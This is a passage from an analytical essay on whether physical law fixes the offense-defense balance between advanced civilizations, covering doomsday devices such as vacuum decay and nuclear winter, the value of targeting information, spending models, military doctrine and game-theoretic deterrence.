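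The rule is reasonable once the rival has had time to build. Before then, the defender might be able to stop the rival, because large, thin mirrors are easy to damage with projectiles. Commenters on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* disagree about whether such a contest would be won in space. One expects a single actor to outgrow the rest of the world by seizing resources in space. Another suspects that growth on Earth could give somebody a decisive lead first.

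### How the balance changes with scale

Sandberg does not expect safety to rise steadily with distance. A rival on Mars would be safer than one in Earth orbit because it would have months to move away from a missile. But other solar systems become easier to reach as civilizations learn to travel between stars, so the danger may rise again before the much greater distances across a galaxy reduce it.

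Millidge also concedes that the defender's advantage is small between neighboring stars. Suppose an attacker four light-years away uses the full power of a Sun-like star against one habitat, and the habitat can change its velocity by 1 meter per second. During the eight-year targeting lag, the habitat could move about 250,000 kilometers. A beam wide enough to cover everywhere it might be would still be more than a million times as intense as sunlight at Earth. To dilute the beam to the strength of sunlight, the habitat would need to be able to change its velocity by about 1.2 kilometers per second every eight years, which no rocket could keep up for long.

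But the attacker would be using a whole star's power against a single habitat. If the defender had a million habitats far apart, the attacker would have to attack them one at a time or divide its beam. Guided projectiles would also be more dangerous than they are between galaxies. A projectile launched from four light-years away at 0.9 times the speed of light would give the defender at most about five months of warning.

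Sandberg expects peace between clusters of galaxies because the universe is expanding. In a few hundred billion years, the expansion will have carried the clusters so far apart that no weapon could cross from one to another.

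## Doomsday devices that known physics permits

Distance protects a civilization from weapons that have to find and hit each target. A doomsday device would not need to be aimed, because it would kill everyone, including its owner. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described one in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. Air Force Magazine reprinted part of the book in 2014 as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*.

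Kahn imagined a $10 billion machine whose only function was to destroy all human life. It might lie thousands of feet underground, out of an enemy's reach. A computer connected to hundreds of sensors would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. A Soviet leader who ordered an attack would therefore kill the Soviet population too.

A doomsday device differs from a very large weapon, whose owner hopes to survive using it, and from an accident, which nobody intends. The same physical process could produce all three. An experiment that destroyed the Earth by mistake would be an accident, but a state that threatened to run the same experiment on purpose would have a doomsday device.

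### A poor fit for the offense-defense balance

Suppose a doomsday device costs K and no defense can stop it. The least an attacker must spend is then K, whatever the defender's budget D, so the offense-defense balance is K/D. For Kahn's machine and a defender that spends $1 trillion, the balance is 0.01. If the defender spends $10 trillion, the balance falls to 0.001, even though the attack is no easier. The defender can still spend money to stop others from building or triggering the device, but it cannot protect any territory or target from the device itself.

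The ratio also leaves out what the attacker loses. If costs include lost well-being, which Garfinkel and Dafoe mention as one possible measure, an attacker who wants to live loses everything it has, while one who doesn't care about survival spends only K. The balance then depends on the attacker's motives, which physical law does not determine.

The table lists the main candidates, starting with those that physicists understand best.

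| Candidate | Physical standing | What it could destroy | How fast it would spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid steered toward a planet | Established | Life on one planet | Years to arrive |
| Salted nuclear weapons, which leave lasting radioactivity | Established | Life on one planet, at most | Days to months |
| Nuclear winter, caused by smoke from burning cities | Established mechanism, disputed severity | Farming on one planet | Weeks |
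| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter | Conjectural | A planet or star, perhaps more | Slower than light |
| Decay of the vacuum | Conjectural | Everything it reaches | Almost the speed of light |

### Nuclear weapons

The explosions of today's nuclear weapons are far too weak to sterilize a planet. Two thousand warheads of 300 kilotons each would release 600 megatons, less than a hundred-thousandth of the energy of the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. To kill people everywhere, the weapons would have to spread radioactivity through the atmosphere or block sunlight worldwide.

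A salted nuclear weapon contains a material that becomes radioactive when neutrons from the explosion hit it. The physicist Leo Szilard warned in 1950 that such weapons could in principle kill everyone on Earth. But for a given number of radioactive atoms, designers would have to choose between a short half-life, which gives intense radiation that fades soon enough for people to wait it out in shelters, and a long one, which gives weaker radiation that lasts. The usual example, cobalt-60, has a half-life of 5.3 years, so about a thousandth of it remains after 53 years. Wind and rain would also spread it unevenly. A state that had prepared shelters for decades of use might therefore save some of its people.

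The darkness after a nuclear war could kill more people than fallout. In CISAC's lecture summary *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon estimates that explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, ten times as many as fallout. He thinks environmental change and social breakdown could ruin agriculture and kill ten times as many people as the explosions, a toll approaching the population of the planet.

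Nuclear winter would begin with fires in cities. If their soot reached the stratosphere, rain could not wash it out, and sunlight would heat it, helping to keep it aloft for years. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses simulations with 5 million tonnes of soot for a war between India and Pakistan and 150 million tonnes for one between the United States and Russia. The smaller war would cause thousands of additional deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia.

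A rough calculation shows how much light the soot could block. Spread evenly around the Earth, 150 million tonnes is about 0.29 grams per square meter. A gram of soot can block the light falling on roughly 7.5 square meters, so the share of overhead sunlight that gets through is about

e^(−0.29 × 7.5) ≈ 11%

The 5 million tonnes of soot would block about 7% of sunlight. Beyond a certain point, more soot makes little difference, because once 89% of sunlight is blocked, another 150 million tonnes could block only the remaining 11%.

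These calculations assume that the soot reaches the stratosphere. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, found large uncertainties at every step, including how much of a modern city would burn and how high the smoke would rise. Many older studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, while the largest scenario in the review has 2,000.

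According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, researchers largely agree that a lot of soot at that height would cool the planet, but disagree about how much would get there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to expect severe cooling, while those at the American nuclear weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross attributes much of the split to the interests of their institutions. Those interests may explain why each side stresses different uncertainties, but resolving the disagreement will take better evidence about fires and smoke. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

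Some scientists call the danger of nuclear winter "self-assured destruction", because even a first strike that met no retaliation could ruin the attacker's harvests. A large arsenal would then work somewhat like a doomsday device, even if its owner didn't intend it to. But it probably would not kill everyone. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes research on foods that could replace part of the lost harvests, so the number of deaths would depend heavily on how survivors responded.

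### Asteroids

The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued in 1994 that any technology able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one toward it. They thought misuse might be a greater danger than natural impacts, because large impacts are rare. An asteroid 10 kilometers across hits the Earth perhaps once in 100 million years. A deflection system that removed this risk but had a one-in-a-million chance of misuse each year would make such an impact 100 times as likely.

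The attacker can also choose from more asteroids than would hit the Earth naturally. Ignoring the Earth's gravity, about 100 times as many asteroids pass within ten Earth radii of the planet's center as hit it. However, only a few of the asteroids that come near the Earth's orbit are 10 kilometers wide, and the attacker has to steer much more precisely than a defender, who only has to make the asteroid miss.

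Sagan and Ostro's argument is strongest when only one state can move asteroids. A rival with the same technology could deflect an asteroid aimed at Earth, so asteroids are a weak doomsday device between equals unless the attacker also disables the rival's spacecraft.

### Strange matter

Protons and neutrons are made of two kinds of smaller particle, up and down quarks. Strange matter would also contain a third kind, the strange quark, and some physicists have suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. In the worst case, a small lump of it, called a strangelet, would convert every atomic nucleus it touched into more strange matter and grow until it had consumed the planet.

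Nobody has observed a strangelet, and several unproven conditions would have to hold for one to be dangerous. For example, it would have to last long enough to meet other nuclei, and it could not have a positive charge, which would repel them.

Even a strangelet disaster could leave distant people time to react. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that if the destruction spread more slowly than light, astronomers would see growing dark regions before it reached them.

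### Decay of the vacuum

Physicists call the lowest-energy state of space the vacuum. The space around us may be in a false vacuum, a state that is stable against small disturbances but has more energy than some other state, the true vacuum. *Destroying the universe*, a 2026 essay, compares the decay of a false vacuum to the formation of gas bubbles in a newly opened fizzy drink. A bubble of true vacuum releases energy in proportion to its volume, but forming its wall takes energy in proportion to its area. In the simplest case, the energy of a bubble of radius r is

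E(r) = 4πr²σ − (4/3)πr³ε

where σ is the energy of the wall per unit of area and ε is the difference in energy between the two states per unit of volume. A bubble smaller than 2σ/ε shrinks and disappears, while a larger one grows without limit.

The wall of a growing bubble would soon move at almost the speed of light, so there would be almost no warning, however far away the bubble started. No known shield would help, because particles and forces would behave differently inside the bubble and the shield's own atoms would not survive. Spreading a civilization across many habitats would offer no protection, because the bubble would expand in every direction. Using such a bubble as a weapon would be the limiting case of offense dominance, since the attacker would not need to aim and no defense would be possible.

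Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that vacuum decay is "only a local problem", because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away too fast for a bubble of decayed vacuum to reach them. A bubble that started today could reach only galaxies now within about 17 billion light-years, a region with about 5% of the volume of the observable universe. But gravity holds the Milky Way and Andromeda together, so expansion would not protect either from a bubble that started in the other.

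Settlers could stay ahead of a bubble only by traveling away from it at almost the speed of light. *Destroying the universe* presents a model in which frontier galaxies survive if settlement moves fast enough, but slower settlers lose almost everything they have colonized.

### What cosmic rays rule out

In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether a particle accelerator could trigger vacuum decay by accident. They pointed out that nature had already run more violent experiments. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and when one with energy E hits a stationary particle of mass m, the energy available to create something new is about

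√(2Emc²)

The most energetic cosmic ray ever detected carried about 50 joules. If it hit a proton directly, the collision energy would be about 50 times that of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator. Many such collisions have happened during the Earth's history without destroying it. The same reasoning applies to strangelets, because cosmic rays have also struck the planets and the Moon for billions of years.

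The flaw in this reasoning is that such a disaster would leave no observers in the place it destroyed, so our survival might show that disasters are rare, or only that we have been lucky. For strange matter, Tegmark and Bostrom avoid this problem by citing the survival of other planets and very old stars, whose destruction would not necessarily have killed us. This approach doesn't work for vacuum decay, since nobody would see the bubble before it arrived.

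For that case, Tegmark and Bostrom use the date of the Earth's formation. If the average time between disasters is τ, a region survives for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late enough to imply with 99.9% confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years. They assume that nature triggers such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, which puts the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

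Kent objected to the first version of this argument in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. If a hazard threatens only planets that already exist, a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is the same whenever it forms, so its formation date gives no evidence about the hazard. The objection does not apply to vacuum decay, which would also prevent new planets from forming. The longer version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper uses the formation date only where evidence from other planets and stars fails.

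Kent also noted that under cautious assumptions, nature may trigger disasters only ten times as often as accelerators, which would raise the upper bound on the risk to one in ten billion. Kent thought even a risk of one in a trillion may be too high, because the loss would include all future generations.

None of these limits covers a device that does something nature never does. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit leaves out disasters that become possible only with new technology. Cosmic rays collide two particles at a time, so *Destroying the universe* concludes that these collisions are very weak evidence about what a galactic civilization could do by deliberately combining many particles.

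### Whether anyone could trigger vacuum decay

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, surveyed physicists about vacuum decay and received 20 replies. On average, respondents gave a 45.6% chance that our vacuum is false and, if it is, an 18.8% chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay.

The answers behind the second average were sharply split, with 11 respondents answering 0% and five answering 90% or more. Several of the skeptics argued that if anything could trigger decay, the extreme heat of the early universe or some later natural event would already have done so. The other group argued that a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything the laws of physics allow. This is a stronger claim than Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, since Bostrom accepted that some possible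 capabilities might be too difficult to develop.

The survey is weak evidence about what physicists in general believe. The researchers identified 105 suitable experts, but some declined to take part because they feared the media would use the results to suggest that current experiments are dangerous. Stone and colleagues suspect the same fear led some respondents to give low answers.

*Destroying the universe* puts the chance that an advanced civilization could trigger vacuum decay at about 25%, but calls it very unlikely that one could do so with only the Solar System's resources. For the best-understood kind of decay, the total energy required is small, and the main obstacle is controlling matter precisely enough. If so, comparing the attacker's and defender's energy supplies cannot show whether the weapon is possible.

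### Whether a doomsday machine would deter

According to the Hudson Institute, which Kahn helped to found, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to cause accidents, and controllable. A doomsday machine is frightening, and a computer could make its response inexorable. But Kahn rejected it because a failure would kill too many people and nobody could intervene. Putting people in charge would not solve the problem, because no government would want to give a few individuals the power to end the world. The threat would also be less believable if those individuals had to choose to kill themselves.

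A numerical example supports Kahn's concern about failure. Suppose that without the machine, there is a 1% chance each year of a war that kills a tenth of humanity. With it, there is a 0.05% chance each year that deterrence fails or a fault sets the machine off, killing everyone. The machine halves the average number of deaths in the first year, but over 1,000 years the chance that it kills everyone reaches 39%.

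A mature civilization could build a more reliable machine, but might also keep it for much longer. If the chance of an error is one in ten million per year, the chance of at least one error in a million years is almost 10%. An enemy or a third party might also feed its sensors false signals.

Kahn expected a rival to build its own machine. He imagined each side publishing a list of acts that would make its machine destroy the world, and guessed that the first act on each list would be building a rival machine. Technological parity makes this problem worse, because neither side can count on being the only one with a machine.

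Another of Kahn's reasons was that the United States and the Soviet Union both had too much to lose, which may not be true of everyone. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours about a possible civilization that wants to take resources from its neighbors because it believes they cause suffering. A more extreme version might accept its own destruction to end the suffering, but it would have reason to use a doomsday device immediately instead of keeping it as a deterrent.

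Between technologically mature rivals, a device that destroys only one planet would threaten its owner more than an enemy spread across many planets. Vacuum decay would threaten both, but its owner could not survive a test, so the enemy would have to rely on theory to believe that the device works. Second-strike forces can deter without either problem, as long as the enemy has something it cannot move or replace.

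### As safe as the least careful member

If even one device like this is feasible, settling more star systems creates more people who could use it. Jordan Stone, who led the survey of physicists, develops this argument in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*. If each of n independent systems has a probability p of triggering the device in a given century, the chance that at least one does so is

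1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 100 billion systems and a p of one in a trillion, this is almost 10% per century.

The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Stone quotes, notes that settlement also protects against local disasters, so safety first rises and then falls as a civilization spreads. Suppose each settlement has a 1% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying everyone, and that survivors resettle any lost worlds. A civilization with one settlement has a 1% chance of extinction per century. With five settlements, the chance falls to about five in a billion. It then rises with every new settlement, reaching 63% with a billion of them.

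One reply is that the calculation treats each system's risk as independent, while the largest uncertainty, whether physics permits the device at all, is the same for all of them. If physics rules the device out, the risk from it is zero in every system. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that vacuum decay can be triggered should therefore put the total risk from it at no more than 25%, however many systems people settle.

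Stone considers moral convergence one of the best reasons to worry less. If advanced civilizations tend to reach similar values, or run on similar AIs, they might all refuse to build such a device. But the agreement would have to be almost perfect: to keep the total risk below 1% over a billion years, 100 billion systems would need an average risk per system below one in 10²⁰ per century.

The remaining replies rely on prevention. A galactic authority could limit how many resources each civilization controls, or place monitors in every system to look for the necessary equipment. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* concedes that an authority this powerful might become corrupt or trigger the disaster itself. Resource limits would fail if the device needed little energy. An authority 1,000 light-years away would learn of a forbidden project at least 1,000 years late, so the monitors would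 need the power to stop it themselves.

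## What intelligence still decides between equals

The argument that physical law sets the balance between attack and defense also depends on two other premises. Extra intelligence must make little difference between rivals with equally good weapons, and the physical balance must govern how their conflicts go.

Intelligence could matter by replacing energy, a trade-off Sandberg described to 80,000 Hours. An attacker that knows exactly what its enemy thinks can send a letter that wins the enemy over. If it knows only where the enemy is standing, it can aim a laser at the heart. With less information it needs a machine gun, and with less still it has to blow up the whole area. Sandberg therefore worries more about computer viruses and very persuasive ideas than about explosions.

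### What a bit of information is worth

Suppose a space habitat is somewhere in a volume V, and each shot destroys everything in a smaller volume v. Without more information, the attacker needs about V/v shots to be sure of a hit. A bit of information answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely, so each bit halves the volume left to attack. After n bits, the number of shots is

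V / (v × 2ⁿ)

If V is a cube 1,000 kilometers on a side and v is one cubic kilometer, the attacker needs a billion shots with no information, about a million after 10 bits, about 1,000 after 20, and one after 30.

The first bit of information saves 500 million shots, while the thirtieth saves one. The attacker should therefore stop gathering information when the next bit would take more resources than the shots it would save. If each bit takes as many resources as 1,000 shots, the most efficient plan is to learn 19 bits and fire about 1,900 shots. This plan uses the equivalent of about 21,000 shots, nearly 50,000 times fewer than a blind attack.

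The defender can add uncertainty, which is also measured in bits. A thousand perfect decoys cancel about 10 bits. Doubling the distance the habitat can move before a shot arrives takes about twice the propellant, but it makes the volume the habitat might be in eight times larger, which cancels three bits. Against a beam, which hits everything along its path, only sideways movement helps, so doubling the distance cancels two bits.

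Random movement also sets a minimum number of shots that the attacker needs, however intelligent it is. If the habitat can reach any part of a 1,000-cubic-kilometer region during the targeting lag, that minimum is about 1,000 shots. The habitat has to choose its course by a truly random physical process, such as radioactive decay, because an intelligent attacker might work out any formula the habitat used.

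False information can be worse for the attacker than none. If the defender tricks it into believing the habitat is in the wrong half of the cube, it can fire half a billion shots and miss with all of them. ODNI, which oversees American intelligence agencies, expects that the more one side gains from its information systems, the harder its enemies will try to disrupt them. Russia already jams the satellite signals that guide Ukraine's HIMARS rockets. If jamming makes a rocket's typical error ten times as large, hitting a small target takes about 100 times as many rockets.

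Information helps the attacker most against targets that cannot dodge, such as missile silos and planets, because it stays true for years.

### How spending changes the balance

An attacker can also use intelligence to find gaps in a defense, but the number of gaps depends partly on how much both sides spend. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that as both sides spend more, attackers often benefit first, by exploiting gaps, and defenders benefit later, by closing them.

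Their model of a ground invasion has a front with N points where the attacker might strike. No more than M troops can usefully fight at one point, because crowded troops get in each other's way and make an easy target. To break through, the attacker needs more than B times as many troops as the defender has there. The defender cannot tell where the attack will come, so it spreads its army D evenly. The attacker puts M troops at as many points as it can, and at each of them the force that breaks through is

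M − BD/N

or zero if this is negative. The table uses ten points and a B of 2, and it measures armies in units of M.

| Size of defender's army | Force that breaks through if the attacker's army is equal | Least the attacker needs to get 1 unit through | Offense-defense balance for that aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.25 |
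| 5 | 0 | No army is enough | No limit |

Every row has the same weapons and border, but the balance favors defense, then offense, then defense again. The smallest attacking army cannot get a whole unit through, because it loses some troops even at a thinly held point. Once the defender has 5 units, it can hold every point against the largest force that fits there.

The model also assumes that all points are alike, that losses rise in proportion to the enemy's force, and that no reinforcements arrive during a battle. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that reasonable changes to these assumptions did not remove the pattern. A 1991 model with several dozen parameters, by the political scientist Stephen Biddle and colleagues, also predicts the pattern.

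Deception can change the result by increasing the number of points the defender has to cover. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies ran a long disinformation campaign that made Germany spread its forces among many plausible landing sites. In the model, if both armies have 5 units, doubling the points the defender has to cover from 10 to 20 lets 2.5 units break through instead of none. One bit of information about where the attack will come, enough to rule out half of the original 10 points, halves the force the defender needs to stop every attack, from 5 units to 2.5.

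Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in the search for software flaws. If a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender independently finds and repairs D, the attacker can expect to have

A(N − D)/N

usable flaws. With ten flaws, this is 0.9 if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, and zero if each finds all ten. Smarter searchers find more flaws for the same effort, so making both sides more intelligent has the same effect as increasing their budgets. It helps the attacker at first and the defender later, provided the defender finds flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Parity could help the defender further, because two sides with similar tools tend to find the same flaws, and the attacker cannot use a flaw that the defender has repaired.

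### Missiles and drone swarms

Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that are together enough to produce this pattern:

- A defender that fully covers a point can almost always hold it.
- With enough spending, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of spending, the attacker can greatly outmatch the defender somewhere.
- The attack achieves something if it succeeds at even one point, and nothing if it fails at all of them.

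They doubt that missile defense meets the second condition. Suppose a warship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and 4% of the missiles still hit it. Ten missiles then produce 0.4 hits on average, and 100 missiles produce 4, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors. Expanding both forces therefore keeps helping the attacker. To reverse this, the ship would have to block every path a missile could take, but so many interceptors would probably get in each other's way or destroy one another.

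Defensive drones might be able to fill the airspace around a target. They can hover, coordinate closely and attack several enemy drones in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible but far from certain that very large swarms would eventually favor the defender.

If the balance between attack and defense changes with spending, physical law cannot fix it at one value, even for one kind of conflict. Physical facts limit how many weapons fit in a space and how many ways an attack can arrive, but the rivals choose how much to spend.

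### Biddle on how armies use their weapons

In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle argues that the same technological change can have opposite effects, depending on how armies use their forces. By 1914, firepower had made it suicidal to advance in a mass across open ground. The best armies learned to survive by using cover, spreading out, moving in small groups while others fired at the enemy, and keeping reserves behind the front. Biddle calls these methods the modern system. Mastering it lets an army avoid most of the enemy's firepower, while armies without it suffer more as weapons improve.

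Biddle's examples include Iraq in 1991, which had modern equipment but used it badly, and North Vietnam, which fought skillfully with poorer equipment. Biddle also reports that standard measures of military strength predict the winners of wars no better than a coin flip. A review of Biddle's book, also titled *Military Power* (2005), describes the claim more cautiously, saying that how armies use their forces matters as much as their numbers and technology.

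Biddle applied the argument to Ukraine in Military Times' *Why new tech hasn’t revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023). Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half their original tanks in a year and a half. But in 1943 Germany lost 113% of the tanks it had at the start of the year, and few people concluded that tanks were obsolete. Biddle also estimated that Ukrainian artillery caused about eight Russian casualties per 100 rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. So drones and guided shells had made less difference than their accuracy might suggest, because soldiers had adapted by spreading out and hiding.

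The war has changed since the period those figures cover. *How Ukraine’s Drone War Is Forcing the U.S. Army to Rewrite Its Battle Doctrine* (2025) attributes about 70% of Russian casualties to drones and reports that surveillance drones have eliminated traditional cover and concealment. The Australian Army Research Centre finds that older ideas about air defense and the safety of rear areas are insufficient against cheap, massed drones. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defense minister, calls the change in warfare a revolution in the title of *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026).

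This evidence weakens Biddle's claim that change in Ukraine has been gradual more than it weakens the claim that methods matter. Zagorodnyuk's article is about how Ukraine is changing military doctrine, and the Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026) warns that technology without doctrine makes an army vulnerable.

Two technologically mature rivals would both know the best methods, which should remove much of the advantage Biddle describes. Biddle found surprisingly little change over time in the results of battles between armies that had both mastered the modern system. But rivals with the same knowledge and weapons could still differ in how well they fight, because some may be unable to use the methods they know. Biddle thinks many armies fail to adopt the modern system because it creates political and social problems. A ruler who fears a coup, for instance, may not let junior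 officers act independently.

### Whether the balance has ever shifted much

If technology rarely changes the balance, the physical limits of technology may matter less than the argument assumes. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, points out that the share of people killed in wars each year varied greatly between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-term trend, even as airstrikes and tanks replaced swords and horses. Computing has also become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s without giving hackers or defenders a decisive advantage.

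Tabarrok suggests that technology changes the balance of power so little because every attacker must also defend. An invader must hold the land it takes, and a hacker must protect their own computers. A weapon that made attacks easier would help each of two equal rivals to attack but make it harder for each to defend. This explanation does not apply to an attacker with nothing to protect, such as a terrorist who wants to destroy the world.

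In *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, Cullen O'Keefe replies that war deaths do not measure the balance. The balance usually concerns two particular states and a particular territory, while global deaths combine many conflicts. A strong defense can also increase deaths by making a war longer, as may have happened in the First World War.

O'Keefe suggests looking at changes in territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30% of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups 100,000 years ago almost certainly controlled less than 1%. But a state with far more resources can conquer its neighbors even when defense has the advantage, so territory is an imperfect measure of the balance too. O'Keefe also argues that a temporary advantage for attackers may be enough, because a destroyed society gains nothing if the balance later shifts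 back toward defense.

Past deaths are also a poor guide to weapons that nobody has wanted to use. Gwern made this point about salted nuclear weapons in a comment on Tabarrok's essay. Only a few countries have been able to build them, and only for a few decades, so their absence from the record is weak evidence about what they could do.

Defenders' responses can also hide a change in the balance. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* describes a case in which $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The carrier's owner will pay for any protection that costs less than the carrier, so the losses will be much smaller than the prices suggest. This holds only if such protection exists, and there may be none for a planet whose rival has a beam as powerful as a star.

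The historical record suggests that the balance between attack and defense does not alone determine how often or how severely people fight, though it doesn't show that the balance has been stable. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), Fearon used this record to question whether offensive advantages make war more likely.

### Building, allying and bargaining

Two rivals that start with the same technology and resources can still choose different ways to live. If one stays on planets while the other spreads out among moving habitats, the balance between attack and defense will depend on which one attacks.

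Alliances can change the outcome without changing the balance between attack and defense. Suppose three civilizations each have 100 units of resources, and conquering one takes 1.5 times what it uses for defense. None can conquer another alone, because the attack would take 150 units. Two of them have enough if they can combine their forces, since they have 200 units between them. If the third civilization finds an ally first, the remaining one cannot conquer it.

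Rivals can also bargain. Suppose two of them dispute something worth 100, the first has a 60% chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 in the fighting. War is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the first and 40 − 10 = 30 to the second. Both would therefore prefer any division that gives the first between 50 and 70 to war.

They may fight anyway if they disagree about who would win. If the first side believes it has an 85% chance of winning, it will demand at least 75, while the second will offer no more than 70. Better intelligence could correct the mistake and help them avoid war, but each side has reason to hide its forces because hidden forces are harder to destroy.

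### Whether equally able minds cancel out

Someone who thinks physical law sets the balance can reply that two equally intelligent rivals would see through each other's plans, so neither would gain from being clever. Game theory supports this reply for some conflicts.

Suppose a defender can guard only one of two sites, worth 3 and 1, and the attacker destroys whichever site it chooses unless the defender is guarding it. If the defender always guarded the more valuable site, the attacker would always destroy the other. The defender's best plan is to choose at random, guarding the more valuable site three quarters of the time, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. The attacker then gains 0.75 on average whichever site it attacks.

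An attacker that could predict the defender's choice every time would gain 1.5 on average. Against a truly random choice, even a much more intelligent attacker can gain only half that, 0.75. The defender only has to be clever enough to find the right probabilities and follow them. In games like this, the reply is correct even if only one side becomes more intelligent, although chance still determines which site the attacker destroys.

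Finding the right probabilities is much harder in a large war. A defender with 100 sites and ten ways to protect each has 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some problems of this size have shortcuts, but others may force even a mature civilization to use approximations, which a more capable rival could exploit. Equally capable sides should not expect to gain from each other's approximations, but a mistake by either could still decide a particular war.

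Equal intelligence also doesn't settle conflicts in which both sides can lose. Suppose two rivals each keep 10 if neither attacks. If only one attacks, it keeps 8 and the victim keeps nothing. If both attack, each keeps 4. Peace is stable if each expects the other to wait, but so is war if each expects the other to attack. A rival that wants to keep as much as possible should attack if it thinks the chance of the other attacking is more than one in three. Two equally intelligent rivals with identical weapons could therefore end up at peace or at war, depending on whether they trust each other.

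The rivals can change this game by choosing different forces. Suppose both build forces that can strike back after an attack, so that a lone attacker keeps only 3 and its victim 2, and each keeps 2 if both attack. Waiting is then at least as good as attacking, whatever each rival expects the other to do.
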